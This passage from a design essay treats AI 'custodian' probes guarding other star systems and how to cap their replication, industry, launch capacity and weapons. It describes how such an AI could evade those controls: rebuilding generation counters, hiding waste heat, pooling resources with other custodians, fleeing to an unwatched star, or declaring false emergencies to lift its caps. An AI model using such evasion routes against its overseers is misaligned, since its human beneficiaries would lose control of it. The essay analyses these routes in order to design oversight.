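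If the central computer is on the station, the custodian's AI presumably runs it. This setup would prevent a stray builder from copying itself, but the AI could still order copies. Freitas and Merkle say the safety advantage is clearest when humans directly control the central computer, which they would not do at another star. A superintelligent AI might also design a new custodian without anyone's plans.

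It seems more practical to broadcast permission than plans. A lock on the slow assembler could require an authenticated, single-use code from home for every copy. This suits slow replication because the wait for approval adds little to the schedule. Barlow's probes take about 1,000 years after arrival to launch their first copies, so waiting 8.6 years would add less than 1%. At 100 light years, the wait would be 200 years, or 20%. People at home could therefore approve every copy, even from too far away to direct the work. The weakness is that the custodian maintains the machine that carries the lock.

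Under this arrangement, a custodian that hears nothing from home can make no more copies. Barlow's rule would instead let copying continue by default. The first colonies would ask Earth "Shall we continue?" every 100 years and, if 1,000 years passed without a yes, tell the rest of the network to stop building self-replicating probes. By Barlow's figures, 1,000 years is long enough for a newly arrived probe to finish its factory and begin launching. That may be a reasonable allowance for missed messages on a scientific mission, but it would let custodians make another generation of copies after everyone who had authorised the first was dead.

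### Counting generations

A *generation limit* is a counter that passes from parent to copy, shrinks each time, and stops replication at zero. Ellery (2022) gives a detailed design based on telomeres, the stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres shorten whenever a cell divides, and after about 50 divisions most human cells stop dividing.

Ellery's machine keeps its instructions in magnetic core memory, an old technology that stores each bit in a small magnetic ring. It resists radiation well, and the Apollo guidance computer used it. Attached to the memory is a tail of blank cells, one for each generation the designers allow. Copying then takes four steps:

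1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many offspring the parent will make in this generation, normally two.
3. The parent assembles blank hardware for an offspring, including a tail of the same reduced length.
4. The parent copies its instructions into the offspring's memory.

Ellery prefers removing a physical cell from the tail to reducing a number in software because physical removal is more robust. The parent's tail has to shrink along with the offspring's because a machine, unlike a biological cell that divides, still exists after it copies itself. If only the offspring had shorter tails, the original could keep making first-generation copies forever.

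If the first machine has a tail of three cells, it removes one and builds two offspring, giving three machines with two cells each. Those three build six more, giving nine with one cell each. The nine build 18 more, and the resulting 27 machines have no cells left, so they cannot copy themselves.

Ellery expects the tail to work reliably when each machine makes one offspring per generation. Making two with identical tails requires a second counting loop, which is the weak point because its failure can lead to uncontrolled replication. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells often switch on an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres. Judging from the design, a runaway could start if the loop never ended. The parent loses a cell from its tail once per generation rather than once per offspring, so it could keep making offspring of the same generation without using up any more of its tail.

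As a last safeguard, Ellery proposes a disabling program, a kind of computer virus held in memory. If the machine begins a third pass through the two-offspring loop, the program overwrites the neural networks that control the machine so that they do nothing except output their own settings. Ellery prefers this to setting all the networks' connections to zero, because tiny metal whiskers can grow across gaps in circuits and might reconnect some. The program helps only if the failure of the second counter does not also disable the trigger.

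A simpler remedy is to allow one offspring per generation and leave out the second counter. By Ellery's figures, reaching a population of 1.5 million would then take 20 or 21 generations instead of 13. A custodian does not need to multiply quickly, though someone industrialising the Moon might object to the delay.

### How many machines a counter allows

Ellery gives the population after *i* generations as P = (1 + r)<sup>i</sup>, where *r* is the number of offspring each machine makes per generation. The 1 stands for the parent, which survives and keeps copying. With two offspring per machine, the population triples each generation, so 13 generations give 3<sup>13</sup> = 1,594,323 machines, which is the 1.5 million in Ellery's example.

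For 24 generations, the formula gives 3<sup>24</sup>, or about 282 billion, but the paper gives 424 billion. The larger number matches a formula in Ellery and Eiben's earlier paper that adds the populations of all the generations (3 + 9 + 27 + … + 3<sup>24</sup>). Each term already includes the surviving machines from earlier generations, so the sum counts them repeatedly. If every machine survives, 282 billion is correct. An inspector who relied on the larger figure could overlook about 141 billion unauthorised machines.

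The number of machines also depends on whether parents keep copying themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares two rules. If every machine makes two offspring in each cycle, there are nine machines after two cycles. If every machine makes two offspring once and then stops, there are seven. The difference grows quickly with further cycles.

| Generations allowed | One offspring per generation | Two offspring per generation | Two offspring once, then the parent stops |
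|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 63 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1,594,323 | 16,383 |
| 24 | about 17 million | about 282 billion | about 34 million |

If a fault in the second counter let every machine make three offspring instead of two, 13 generations would produce about 67 million machines, 42 times the intended number.

A generation limit works only if the number of generations is small. Barlow expects that exploring the galaxy in hops of 100 light years would take about 1,000 generations. Even if each machine made only one copy per generation, the population could double 1,000 times, to about 10<sup>301</sup> machines, so a limit that high would have no practical effect. Designers would have to combine the generation limit with long hops or a separate limit on the total number of machines.

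A more basic weakness is that the counter guards against malfunction, not against an intelligent machine that wants more copies. The tail is made of the same magnetic cells as the rest of the memory, so a custodian that can build a copy can also build one with a longer tail or no tail at all. Ellery and Eiben avoid much of this problem by giving their lunar machines simple controllers that cannot learn and radios that can only receive. A custodian that has to judge whether a visitor is a rival or a beneficiary would need to be far more intelligent. Jacobstein concedes that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most built-in controls. He was thinking of people, but a custodian that wanted to multiply would be the same kind of adversary, and it would have physical access to the controls.

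### Choosing a cap

The right cap depends on how many star systems people want to hold, which may be few. The case for early custody is strongest for nearby stars, and Barlow's first step would be to launch probes from home to the nearest 10 to 100, all within about 20 light years. Custodians for those stars would not need to copy themselves. Designers could send two or three to each star, with a limited workshop and a stock of electronics. A fleet of 300 would be expensive, but people could count and inspect every probe before launch.

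Self-copying becomes attractive only for more distant systems, where there is less reason to hurry. If people still want it, a few branch sites with a short generation limit seem better than copying everywhere. A tail of five cells is enough for five levels of sites. Each branch site could also require a code from home for every full probe, and the custodians it sends elsewhere could lack slow assemblers. Builders have little reason to want more copying than this. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that no one would make unlimited replication a design priority, and that builders would give their probes only as much ability to replicate as they needed.

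Combining limits is sensible but easy to overrate. Ellery and Eiben modelled their safeguards on the Royal Navy's layered air defence, in which each layer deals with whatever gets past the one before. The layers help most when they fail for different reasons. A generation counter, a lock that requires a code and a disabling program could all stop an accidental runaway, but a custodian that can rewire its own assembler might defeat all three. Withholding a part it needs to copy itself would do more than adding a fourth piece of software. Ellery and Eiben warn, in discussing machines that learn and evolve, that "partial control is no control" because it creates a false sense of safety.

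### Signs that a cap is failing

The Foresight guidelines call for replicating systems to be traceable and leave an audit trail. For a custodian, this could be a register of every slow assembler, listing its parent, serial number and the vitamin parts it used. Ellery's counter would make the register easy to check, since parent and offspring should have tails of equal length after each round of copying. A tail longer than the parent's would suggest that someone had rebuilt the machine. Three offspring from the same parent and generation would mean that the second counter had failed.

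If the stock of vitamin parts shrinks faster than the recorded copies and repairs would require, the custodian may be building something it has not reported. If the stock shrinks more slowly than expected, the custodian may have learned to make the parts itself, in which case the stock no longer limits how many copies it can make. Inspectors should therefore look for the ability to make copies as well as for copies. The first sign might be a furnace that can produce its own linings, or a laboratory that has begun to make working chips.

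At most sites, the custodian would keep these records about itself. A neighbouring station could check some of them from a distance, since Barlow would have every colony build telescopes to survey nearby stars. Rapid growth would be hard to hide from these telescopes. Freitas estimated that runaway replicators on Earth would warm the planet by at least 4°C within two years, and a fast-growing industry around another star would also give off waste heat. One extra assembler would not stand out in a station that already runs furnaces. But if each copy takes 1,000 years, inspectors would have ten centuries to find an unauthorised assembler before it finished its first copy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* expects a careful AI to keep replication slow and auditable of its own accord. Designers who cannot count on that could require slow replication, so that people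 would have time to notice if the cap failed.

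## Limiting industry, energy and launch capacity

A custodian that never copies itself could still build enough industry to dominate its star system and could launch something to another star. Designers could limit both by capping the power it generates, the energy it stores, the mass it processes, its computing and its launchers. Most of the entries below are inferences.

| What to cap | How an inspector could measure it | How a custodian could get around the measurement |
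|---|---|---|
| Power | Heat leaving the radiators | Store some of the energy or beam it away |
| Stored energy | Power generated minus heat shed, plus stocks of fuel | Keep the energy as a few kilograms of nuclear fuel |
| Processed mass | Pits, waste heaps and dust | Build from common elements, which leave less waste |
| Computing | The number of chips and the heat they shed | Run the chips colder |
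| Launchers | Length, magnets and large mirrors | Build a launcher that has another use, such as a power beam |

### Waste heat

Heat is the most useful of these measurements because a large industry cannot avoid producing it. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, considers how astronomers might find alien computers by their warmth, and notes that the only ways to keep energy from coming back out as heat are to store it, which works until the store is full, or to send it away in a narrow beam. An inspector could therefore compare the power a station generates with the heat it sheds. Any gap would be energy going into a store or a beam, either of which could be used to launch a probe.

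A custodian could make its heat less obvious by running its radiators colder, but they would have to be much larger. The area needed to shed a given amount of power is proportional to 1/T<sup>4</sup>, where T is the absolute temperature. By Garrett's figures, a one-gigawatt station needs about one square kilometre of radiator at room temperature and about 11,000 square kilometres at 30 kelvin.

Telescopes at other stars would be little help in enforcing a gigawatt cap, so the sensors that enforce it would have to be in the custodian's own system. Garrett estimates that existing surveys could detect about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts of cold waste heat from 33 light years away, which is 70 billion times the cap. At 4.3 light years the threshold would be about 10<sup>18</sup> watts, and an industry that started at one gigawatt and doubled every year would take 30 years to reach it. *Stellar J-Harvesting*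 (2026) describes a way to draw about the same power from a star's rotation, and calculates that infrared surveys would miss it from about 3,000 light years away.

A power cap also protects any living planet that the custodian is there to preserve. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modelled Earth-like planets whose inhabitants' energy use grows exponentially, and found that the waste heat alone would eventually make such a planet lose its liquid water. A mandate could set a much lower limit for heat released on a planet than in space.

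A cap on power limits computing only loosely. Erasing one bit of data releases a minimum amount of heat, the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. A computer working near that limit could therefore erase 30 times as many bits per joule at 10 kelvin as at room temperature. A custodian could greatly increase its computing without using more power by moving its processors to the cold outer part of the system. Capping the number of chips would limit computing more directly, as long as the custodian cannot make its own.

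### Rates and stocks

A power cap restricts what the custodian can do in a day, but not what it can accumulate over a thousand years. To limit accumulation, designers need to cap a total, such as the energy in storage, the refined metal on site, or all the ore mined since arrival.

Even a small annual allowance for repairs can add up. Freitas's 1980 starship design, which borrowed from the earlier British Daedalus study, allowed about 0.9 kilograms of workshops and spare parts a year for each tonne of equipment. A 500-tonne station would need about 445 kilograms a year, or 445 tonnes over 1,000 years, which is slightly more than the mass of Freitas's entire seed factory. A custodian that recycled its worn parts and hoarded the new ones could build a second station without exceeding its annual allowance. The mandate would therefore also need to cap the total mass of equipment and refined material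 in the system, so that a custodian at the cap would have to remove an old part before keeping a new one.

Stocks are easier to check long afterwards because they leave traces. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, propose searching lunar soil for dust from alien industry, because dust accumulates for billions of years, while a radio search can find only civilisations that were transmitting at the right time. An inspector might likewise learn a custodian's history from the dust on an airless moon. *Self replicating probes in SETI* predicts that processing asteroids would also leave unusual amounts of clay and other debris.

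Freitas's factory would leave a more obvious mark, a pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius, because it digs 3,860 kilograms of ore a second for 500 years to build one starship. But much of that digging is for scarce elements such as molybdenum, and Freitas suggests designing a probe to suit the local rock. A custodian that did this might need only a hundredth to a thousandth as much ore, so a small pit would not prove that it had built little.

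### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the best-known estimate of the energy an interstellar launch programme needs. It concludes that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy they could reach. The estimate assumes that engineers can eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task that anyone can perform.

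"Eternity in Six Hours" describes a plan in which robots take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The swarm converts a third of the sunlight into useful power. Fixed launchers, such as coilguns, which accelerate an object along a row of electromagnets, transfer half of that power to the probes. Each probe carries a rocket only for slowing down at its destination. Launching two 15-tonne fusion-powered probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light would take six hours of the swarm's output. Fission-powered probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach fewer galaxies and would take only about 30 minutes of output.

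All of these times assume that the replicator, the part that arrives and starts building, has a mass of 30 grams, including its AI. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this partly by analogy with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from Freitas's design. At that mass, the six hours become 11,400 years. They consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the weakest, but dust between galaxies matters little to a custodian travelling to the next star.

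A designer should worry more about the swarm of solar collectors than about the launches. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which by their figures would supply about three gigawatts. In their scenario, new collectors power the mining of material for more collectors, which uses up the planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. A custodian with a few gigawatts and no limit on growth would start from about the same point.

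*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes a stock cap under which people develop at most one eighth of the solar system, with a tripwire as they approach that share. The reasoning is that people judge exponential growth badly and tend not to notice a limit until only three doublings remain. At 3.5% growth a year, the space economy would reach an eighth in 400 years and use up the rest in another 60. This cap looks far too generous for a custodian. The Dyson swarm needs less than 0.1% of the planets' mass, so a custodian allowed an eighth of the planets' mass could build more than 100 such swarms. But the paper's argument for setting the limit early, before anyone has an interest in breaking it, also applies to a custodian.

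### What one gigawatt can launch

The energy needed to bring one kilogram to speed *v* is (γ − 1)c<sup>2</sup>, where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v<sup>2</sup>/c<sup>2</sup>). At half the speed of light, γ is about 1.155, so each kilogram takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. A one-gigawatt station generates this in about 160 days. The table gives the time such a station would need to accelerate each replicator, ignoring losses and the fuel for slowing down.

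| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram | Time for 30 grams | Time for 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> joules | about 2 minutes | about 70 years |
| 10% | 4.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules | about 4 hours | about 7,200 years |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules | about 5 days | about 220,000 years |

For launches at half the speed of light, a one-gigawatt cap is either almost useless or very strong, depending on how heavy a replicator has to be. To keep a custodian from saving up enough energy for even one 30-gram launch in 1,000 years, the cap would have to be about 13 kilowatts, which is roughly what five electric kettles use and too little for any station to guard a star system.

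The five days are a lower limit. If the launcher wastes half the energy, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the launch takes ten days. Braking fuel can add far more time because it has to be launched too. A 30-gram replicator that brakes with a fusion rocket has a launch mass of 20 kilograms, which would take the station about nine years to launch. With a fission rocket, the launch mass is 31 tonnes and the launch takes nearly 14,000 years. With an antimatter rocket, the launch mass is 79 grams and the launch takes 13 days, not counting the energy to make the antimatter. A probe might also brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which pushes against the magnetic field of its destination.

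Nobody knows how light a replicator can be. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* considers large ones more feasible with current or near-future human technology, and Marinko's doubts about furnaces and chip factories support that view. But both judgements are about what human engineers could build in the near future. A superintelligent custodian could have a thousand years to make its replicator smaller, so its designers shouldn't rely on the 220,000-year figure.

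The limits make even a heavy replicator safe only if it has to travel fast. At 1% of the speed of light, Barlow's cruising speed, the station could launch 500 tonnes after storing energy for about 70 years, and braking with fusion would add only about 13% to the launch mass. The probe would take 430 years to travel 4.3 light years. A probe that slow would probably lose a race for territory, but a custodian trying to escape its limits does not need to win one, and might accept the wait to reach a neighbouring star where nobody is watching.

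### The fuel that a power cap misses

A ship that carries its own fuel needs hardly any of the station's electricity to reach cruising speed, so a meter on the station's power plant would not record the energy released by that fuel. In Freitas's design, the seed lands on a moon of a giant planet and grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes with a five-gigawatt power plant. Over the next 500 years, the factory builds one starship of 10.7 million tonnes, about 10 million tonnes of which is deuterium and helium-3 for its fusion engines. By a rough calculation, that fuel would release about 45,000 times as much energy as the power plant generates in those 500 years.

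A cap on fuel would easily catch a ship like this. A one-gigawatt reactor that burned the same fuel without waste would need only about 90 kilograms a year, or 90 tonnes in 1,000 years. The ship needs over 100,000 times as much. Collecting it would also be conspicuous, since Freitas's design has about 21 floating factories working in the planet's atmosphere at any time and a tanker bringing fuel to the moon every six or seven days. But a fuel cap could not stop the 30-gram probe, because just over a kilogram of fuel holds enough energy to launch it.

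Limiting the factory's size would also help, because the schedule depends on the factory's growth. Freitas calculates that a seed would need 390,000 years to build the starship without building a factory first. If the seed grew for 1,000 years instead of 500 before starting on the starship, the factory could build three ships every two years.

### Limiting the launcher

Since energy caps cannot reliably stop a light probe, designers would have to limit launchers directly. Fortunately, a launcher for fast probes is probably large even when the probe is tiny. To bring a probe to half the speed of light at a million times Earth's gravity, a coilgun would have to be about 1.4 million kilometres long, nearly four times the distance to the Moon. The launch would last about 18 seconds, during which a 30-gram probe would absorb energy 24,000 times as fast as a one-gigawatt station produces it. The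 station would have to store that energy in advance. Garrett notes that chemical storage holds at most about one electronvolt per atom, so a chemical store for one launch would weigh about 50,000 tonnes.

A laser that pushes a sail can deliver the energy over several days, so it doesn't need a large energy store. But by the end of a five-day push, the probe would be about 200 times as far from the laser as the Earth is from the Sun, and keeping the beam on a small sail at that distance would take a very large mirror.

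A speed limit seems the best single cap on launchers, because a custodian has no legitimate need to send anything out of its system quickly. Travel between planets requires speeds of tens of kilometres a second. A limit of 100 kilometres a second would let the custodian do all its work within the system, but a probe would take about 13,000 years to reach a star 4.3 light years away. Designers could enforce the limit by restricting the length of launch tracks, the size of mirrors and the amount of fuel a ship can hold. These restrictions would not have to be precise, because the gap between permitted and dangerous speeds is so wide. A custodian could still build a bigger launcher in secret, so the caps on industry remain necessary.

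### Pooling

In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Jordan Stone proposes a limit on how many resources anyone in space may own. The limit would be just below the minimum a civilisation would need to cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe, and that minimum might be one star system or a million. Only an enforcer could legally own more, so that it could defeat anyone who broke the rule. Stone points out that several actors who each obey the limit can still exceed it by combining their resources. They might do this without meaning any harm, for example if two civilisations wanted to merge for cultural reasons. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to oversee communications and draw borders, which Stone says is in deep tension with free will.

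Stone also considers doing without an enforcer and relying on civilisations to band together against anyone who owns too much. With billions of civilisations, a few would probably decide that the limit was foolish and pool their resources anyway.

Stone intends the proposal for catastrophes that take huge amounts of energy, and sets aside dangers that need little, including self-replicating spacecraft. It therefore fits custodians badly in one respect, because such a spacecraft is the main danger in their case. The relevant threshold for a custodian could be the few days of output that a 30-gram probe needs.

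Pooling would be a problem even in a system with no settlers. Sending two or three custodians to the same star protects against breakdowns, but three one-gigawatt stations could together supply the energy for a 30-gram launch in less than two days. Custodians that share a design may also agree easily. Designers could set one limit for the whole system and give each of three custodians a fixed third of it. If two failed, the survivor would still be limited to its third. Letting it take over the others' shares would preserve the full capacity to guard the system, but would also give each custodian a reason to want the others gone.

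Settlers make pooling harder to prevent because a custodian could buy power, metal or launches from them while staying within every cap. The limits would have to cover what the custodian uses as well as what it owns.

### What a tight cap costs

A tight cap slows repairs. If an accident destroyed a tenth of a 500-tonne station, and the workshop could make only the 445 kilograms of parts a year that normal wear requires, replacing the loss would take over 110 years even if nothing else broke. The mandate could include an emergency allowance that people at home have to release, but a probe near the closest stars would wait about nine years for their reply. A cap on mining also has to allow for much more ore than finished parts. Freitas estimates that a tonne of factory equipment requires about 27,000 tonnes of ore. At that ratio, even 445 kilograms of parts a year would require some 12,000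 tonnes.

An energy cap would have a smaller effect on observation. Radar range grows only with the fourth root of power, so a tenfold cut in power shortens the range by 44%. Ordinary telescopes need very little power. Freitas calculated that a two-metre telescope could find a comet 100 kilometres wide anywhere within 40 times the Earth-Sun distance. A rival's ship would be far smaller, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect a probe to give off distinctive radiation briefly as it brakes. A custodian watching at the right moment might see it without radar.

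The beneficiaries would inherit a small station and an almost untouched system instead of a working industry. They could bring their own seed and build industry from it, which might take 500 years at Freitas's pace or a few decades at Armstrong and Sandberg's. Either is a long time for people who have just arrived, but they would get to decide what to build.

A cap on launch capacity would also rule out the power beam that Baxter's fictional probe uses to slow later ships, since a beam strong enough to stop a ship could also launch one. This would be a harder loss, because the beneficiaries would have to carry their own braking fuel. To stop from half the speed of light, a fusion-powered ship would have to set out with about 670 kilograms for every kilogram it delivered. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would need only 3.3 kilograms, but the trip to a star 4.3 light years away would take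 43 years instead of nine.

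## Limiting weapons without leaving the territory undefended

Weapons are harder to cap than copies or power, because the number a custodian needs depends on its rivals. A custodian that keeps to its cap may lose to a rival with no cap. But if designers arm it against every rival they can imagine, it will also be strong enough to defy its beneficiaries, who will probably arrive with much less force than an invader. A cap can avoid both problems only if space favours the defender. If a small force can hold off a much larger one, a low cap does little to weaken the territory's defence.

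### Does space favour the defender?

The argument for defence starts with the distance between galaxies. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, both at the limits of technology. Lasers arrive without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But an attacker has to concentrate the beam on a small spot chosen from old information. If the galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, the target has had 5 million years to move somewhere unpredictable by the time the beam arrives.

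Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light. A defender who saw one leave at 90% of the speed of light would have up to 250,000 years to respond, and would only need to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. Invaders who want to land have to brake first, and their exhaust reveals them.

A custodian would fight at much shorter range, where distance protects it less. When a beam arrives from 4.3 light years away, the attacker's information is 8.6 years old. A station that changed its speed by one metre a second at the start of that period could be about 270,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, ignoring the curve of its orbit. Dodging this way would protect the station from a one-gigawatt laser, because a beam spread over the whole area where the station might be would be too weak to do harm. But an attacker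 with the Dyson swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could fill the same area with light hundreds of thousands of times as strong as sunlight on Earth, so dodging would not work.

Warning times shrink too. A projectile launched from 4.3 light years away at 90% of the speed of light would arrive less than six months after the light from its launch. If the custodian missed the launch and first saw the projectile one light-hour away, it would have less than seven minutes of warning.

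There are other reasons for doubt. Planets can't dodge, so a rival could threaten to wreck the territory the custodian is there to preserve, although a rival who wants the planets has some reason not to damage them. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review of Millidge's essay, finds errors in its physics. For example, Millidge suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but a black hole's gravity focuses light. The reviewer thinks the essay's main conclusion may still hold. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that better military technology, mobility and surveillance now favour attackers, but that argument concerns present-day military competition, where the distances are tiny by comparison.

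Custodians probably couldn't protect one another by forming a ring around home, either. Sandberg (2011), in *Von Neumann probes for what?*, points out that buffer zones work badly in space because an attacker can reach the centre without passing through the systems around it. Each custodian would need its own defences.

If defence does have the advantage, a custodian could manage with few weapons. But the same advantage would make its station hard to dislodge for its rightful owners as well as for invaders, which is a reason to worry about giving it any weapons. Forethought similarly argues that if defence is easier than attack, everyone else may be powerless to intervene against a cruel regime.

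### Four ways to arm a custodian

The comparison below is an inference from these arguments.

| Choice | What it could stop | Danger to beneficiaries | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purpose-built arms | Very little, though the custodian could still watch and report | Low | An armed rival takes the station |
| Short-range arms only | A small seed, or a ship that comes close | Low for settlers who keep their distance | A rival attacks from far away |
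| Standing arms under a cap | Any rival weaker than the cap | Constant, but known in advance | A rival learns the cap and brings more |
| A small force that may grow when attacked | Stronger rivals, if there is time to build | Potentially unlimited | The custodian reports an attack that isn't happening |

Even the first choice leaves the custodian with some means of attack. A tug that can move an asteroid can aim it at a target, and a laser strong enough to send messages home might blind a nearby ship. Townsend (2020) describes distinguishing offensive from defensive systems as a challenge even in Earth orbit, where governments can watch each other's satellites every day.

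Short-range weapons can still be useful against an enemy that has landed and is still small. Suppose a weapon has a range of only a few thousand kilometres and its carrier is limited to 100 kilometres a second. The carrier could still travel 40 times the Earth-Sun distance in just under two years. An enemy whose industry doubled every year would grow less than fourfold in that time. Designers could also keep such weapons away from any planet where people were likely to settle.

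The beneficiaries need to know the cap on standing arms to check that the custodian is keeping to it, but publishing the cap also reveals it to rivals. Keeping it secret would help the defence but make violations harder to recognise.

A custodian under any of these caps would also have to give up a common form of deterrence, which is to keep a hidden force that can strike back after a surprise attack. Wiblin includes this in his advice to a galactic defender. But a custodian with a force that could devastate another star system would be far more dangerous than most of the rivals it might deter. People at home could threaten retaliation instead, although they would learn of the attack years later.

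### A 30-gram seed

Early detection can give a custodian years to respond before a rival outgrows it. Suppose a rival lands a 30-gram replicator, Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, and its industry doubles in mass every year. The custodian's station has the mass of Freitas's seed factory, 443 tonnes, and its cap keeps it from growing. The rival matches the station's mass after *n* years, where 30 grams × 2<sup>n</sup> = 443 tonnes, so *n* = log<sub>2</sub>(14.8 million), or about 24 years.

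| Years after landing | Mass of the rival's industry | Station's advantage in mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 grams | 15 million to 1 |
| 10 | 31 kilograms | 14,000 to 1 |
| 15 | 1 tonne | 450 to 1 |
| 20 | 31 tonnes | 14 to 1 |
| 22 | 126 tonnes | 3.5 to 1 |
| 24 | 503 tonnes | none; the rival is ahead |

Finding the rival a year earlier helps as much as doubling the size of the station, and finding it ten years earlier helps as much as making the station a thousand times larger. A designer with spare mass should therefore usually use it for telescopes before weapons.

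The last few years matter most. Sandberg considers what would happen if advanced warfare followed Lanchester's equations, a simple model of how two forces wear each other down, but calls this a big if. In the version for long-range fire, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If both sides' machinery fought equally well per tonne, a station that attacked after 22 years would destroy the rival and lose about 4% of its own mass. After 23 years it would still win but lose 18%, and after 24 years it would be destroyed.

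Some of the assumptions behind this calculation could easily be wrong. A thousand seeds together would need only 14 years to match the station, a one-tonne seed would need about nine, and a 443-tonne seed would match it on arrival. If industry doubled every month instead of every year, a single 30-gram seed would catch up in two years. Freitas's starship, by contrast, takes centuries to reproduce. But according to Centauri Dreams, Freitas later contemplated probes no larger than sewing needles, so designers can't assume that a rival's machines would be slow and heavy.

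The custodian also has to find the seed. At half the speed of light, a 30-gram seed carries about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules of kinetic energy. If it lost this energy evenly over five years of braking with a magnetic sail, it would give off less than three megawatts, about the output of a large wind turbine. It could then land on any of a vast number of small, cold bodies. The custodian might well miss the landing, but it would have most of the next 20 years to notice the heat from a growing factory.

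The calculation fails if the attacker is fast. A 30-gram object that hits the station at half the speed of light releases about as much energy as 100,000 tonnes of TNT. Telescopes and short-range weapons would not be enough against such an attacker. The custodian would also need spare stations, unpredictable orbits and perhaps a laser for deflecting projectiles.

### Who decides that an attack has begun

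Letting the force grow when attacked would keep the custodian weak in peacetime, but somebody has to decide when peacetime is over. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Schmitt held that no law can list every emergency in advance, so ultimate power belongs to whoever can declare one and suspend the law. A custodian that can lift its own cap by announcing an attack has no effective cap, and if nobody can overrule the announcement, it is already a de facto sovereign.

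The custodian could misuse this power without lying. It might mistake an odd comet for a probe, or the beneficiaries' own ship for an invader because the ship's codes were 300 years out of date. A rival could also send decoys that take few resources to make, to provoke the custodian into turning the territory into weapons. In Sandberg's early work on wars between replicators, some conflicts used up resources but never ended, and an emergency power that lasted as long as such a war would never end either.

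One reply is to require confirmation from outside. If a custodian saw the 30-gram seed land and immediately asked for permission from an authority 4.3 light years away, the rival would have only about 12 kilograms of machinery when the answer arrived. At 10 light years, it would have 31 tonnes. Beyond about 12 light years, the rival would overtake the station before the answer arrived. Each year that the seed went unnoticed would reduce that limit by half a light year.

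So people at home could make the decision for the nearest stars, but they would have to rely on evidence from instruments held by the custodian, because no telescope at home could see a 12-kilogram factory in another star system. Sealed cameras that signed their own images would help, as long as the custodian couldn't open them or point them at a fake. For more distant stars, a second custodian, preferably of a different design, could confirm the attack.

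Another possible safeguard is to have an emergency allowance expire automatically, say after ten years, unless people at home renew it. But the weapons would still exist when the permission to build them ran out. The mandate would have to require the custodian to dismantle them, which would leave the job to the same custodian that may have exaggerated the emergency. It would be safer to build the extra weapons around a vitamin part that wears out, although one emergency could still follow another.

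The size of the allowance is also a problem, because an allowance large enough to matter against a fast-growing rival is large enough to threaten the beneficiaries. Permission to double the station's mass once would let it keep pace with a rival that doubles annually for only one year. Permission for five doublings would let the station grow from 443 tonnes to about 14,000, and the beneficiaries might find a station that large impossible to remove.

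Designers could also keep the limits on fast launchers and large mirrors during an emergency, since a custodian can remove a seed from its own system without either. Most other weapons also have defensive uses. For example, a laser that can cripple a settler's ship can also push a projectile off course. Limits on range and location would probably work better than a list of offensive weapons, because an inspector can measure a weapon's location and mirror size without guessing its purpose.

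Of the four choices, short-range arms under a fixed cap, backed by good telescopes, seem the best starting point. Near home, a code from the beneficiaries could release a limited reserve. Farther away, it may be better to accept that a strong enough rival will win than to let the custodian decide how strong it needs to be.

### Article 22 and Japan's Pacific islands

States have tried before to limit the arms of a territorial trustee. After the First World War, the League of Nations let other states govern former German and Ottoman territories on conditions, under arrangements called mandates. Article 22 of its Covenant, as reproduced in the United Nations' *Question of Palestine*, required the governing state to prevent "fortifications or military and naval bases". It also barred military training for the inhabitants, except for police purposes and the defence of the territory. A trustee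 could therefore train local people to defend the territory but could not build a fortress there, even for defence.

The ban also covered the islands that Japan had taken from Germany in 1914: the Marshalls, the Carolines and the Marianas except Guam. Japan eventually fortified them, but historians disagree about when it started. Kobayashi (2021), in *The South Sea Islands and Japanese Mandatory Rule over Them*, finds that Japan had not fortified them when it left the League, which it announced in 1933 and completed in 1935. Kobayashi dates the gradual building of military airfields and the arrival of garrisons to about 1938. Spennemann, in *British Naval Heritage in Micronesia*, dates the start of the base on Wotje, in the Marshalls, to late 1939.

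Other scholars see military purposes earlier. King's *The Islands of the Japanese Mandate in 1937* summarises two of them. Mark Peattie found that between 1934 and 1937 control over the location and design of facilities shifted steadily from the civilian government to the navy. The archaeologist D. Colt Denfeld examined plans for facilities such as Aslito airfield on Saipan, which Japan began building in 1934. Most of the buildings were bombproof, and some had rooms for assembling torpedoes.

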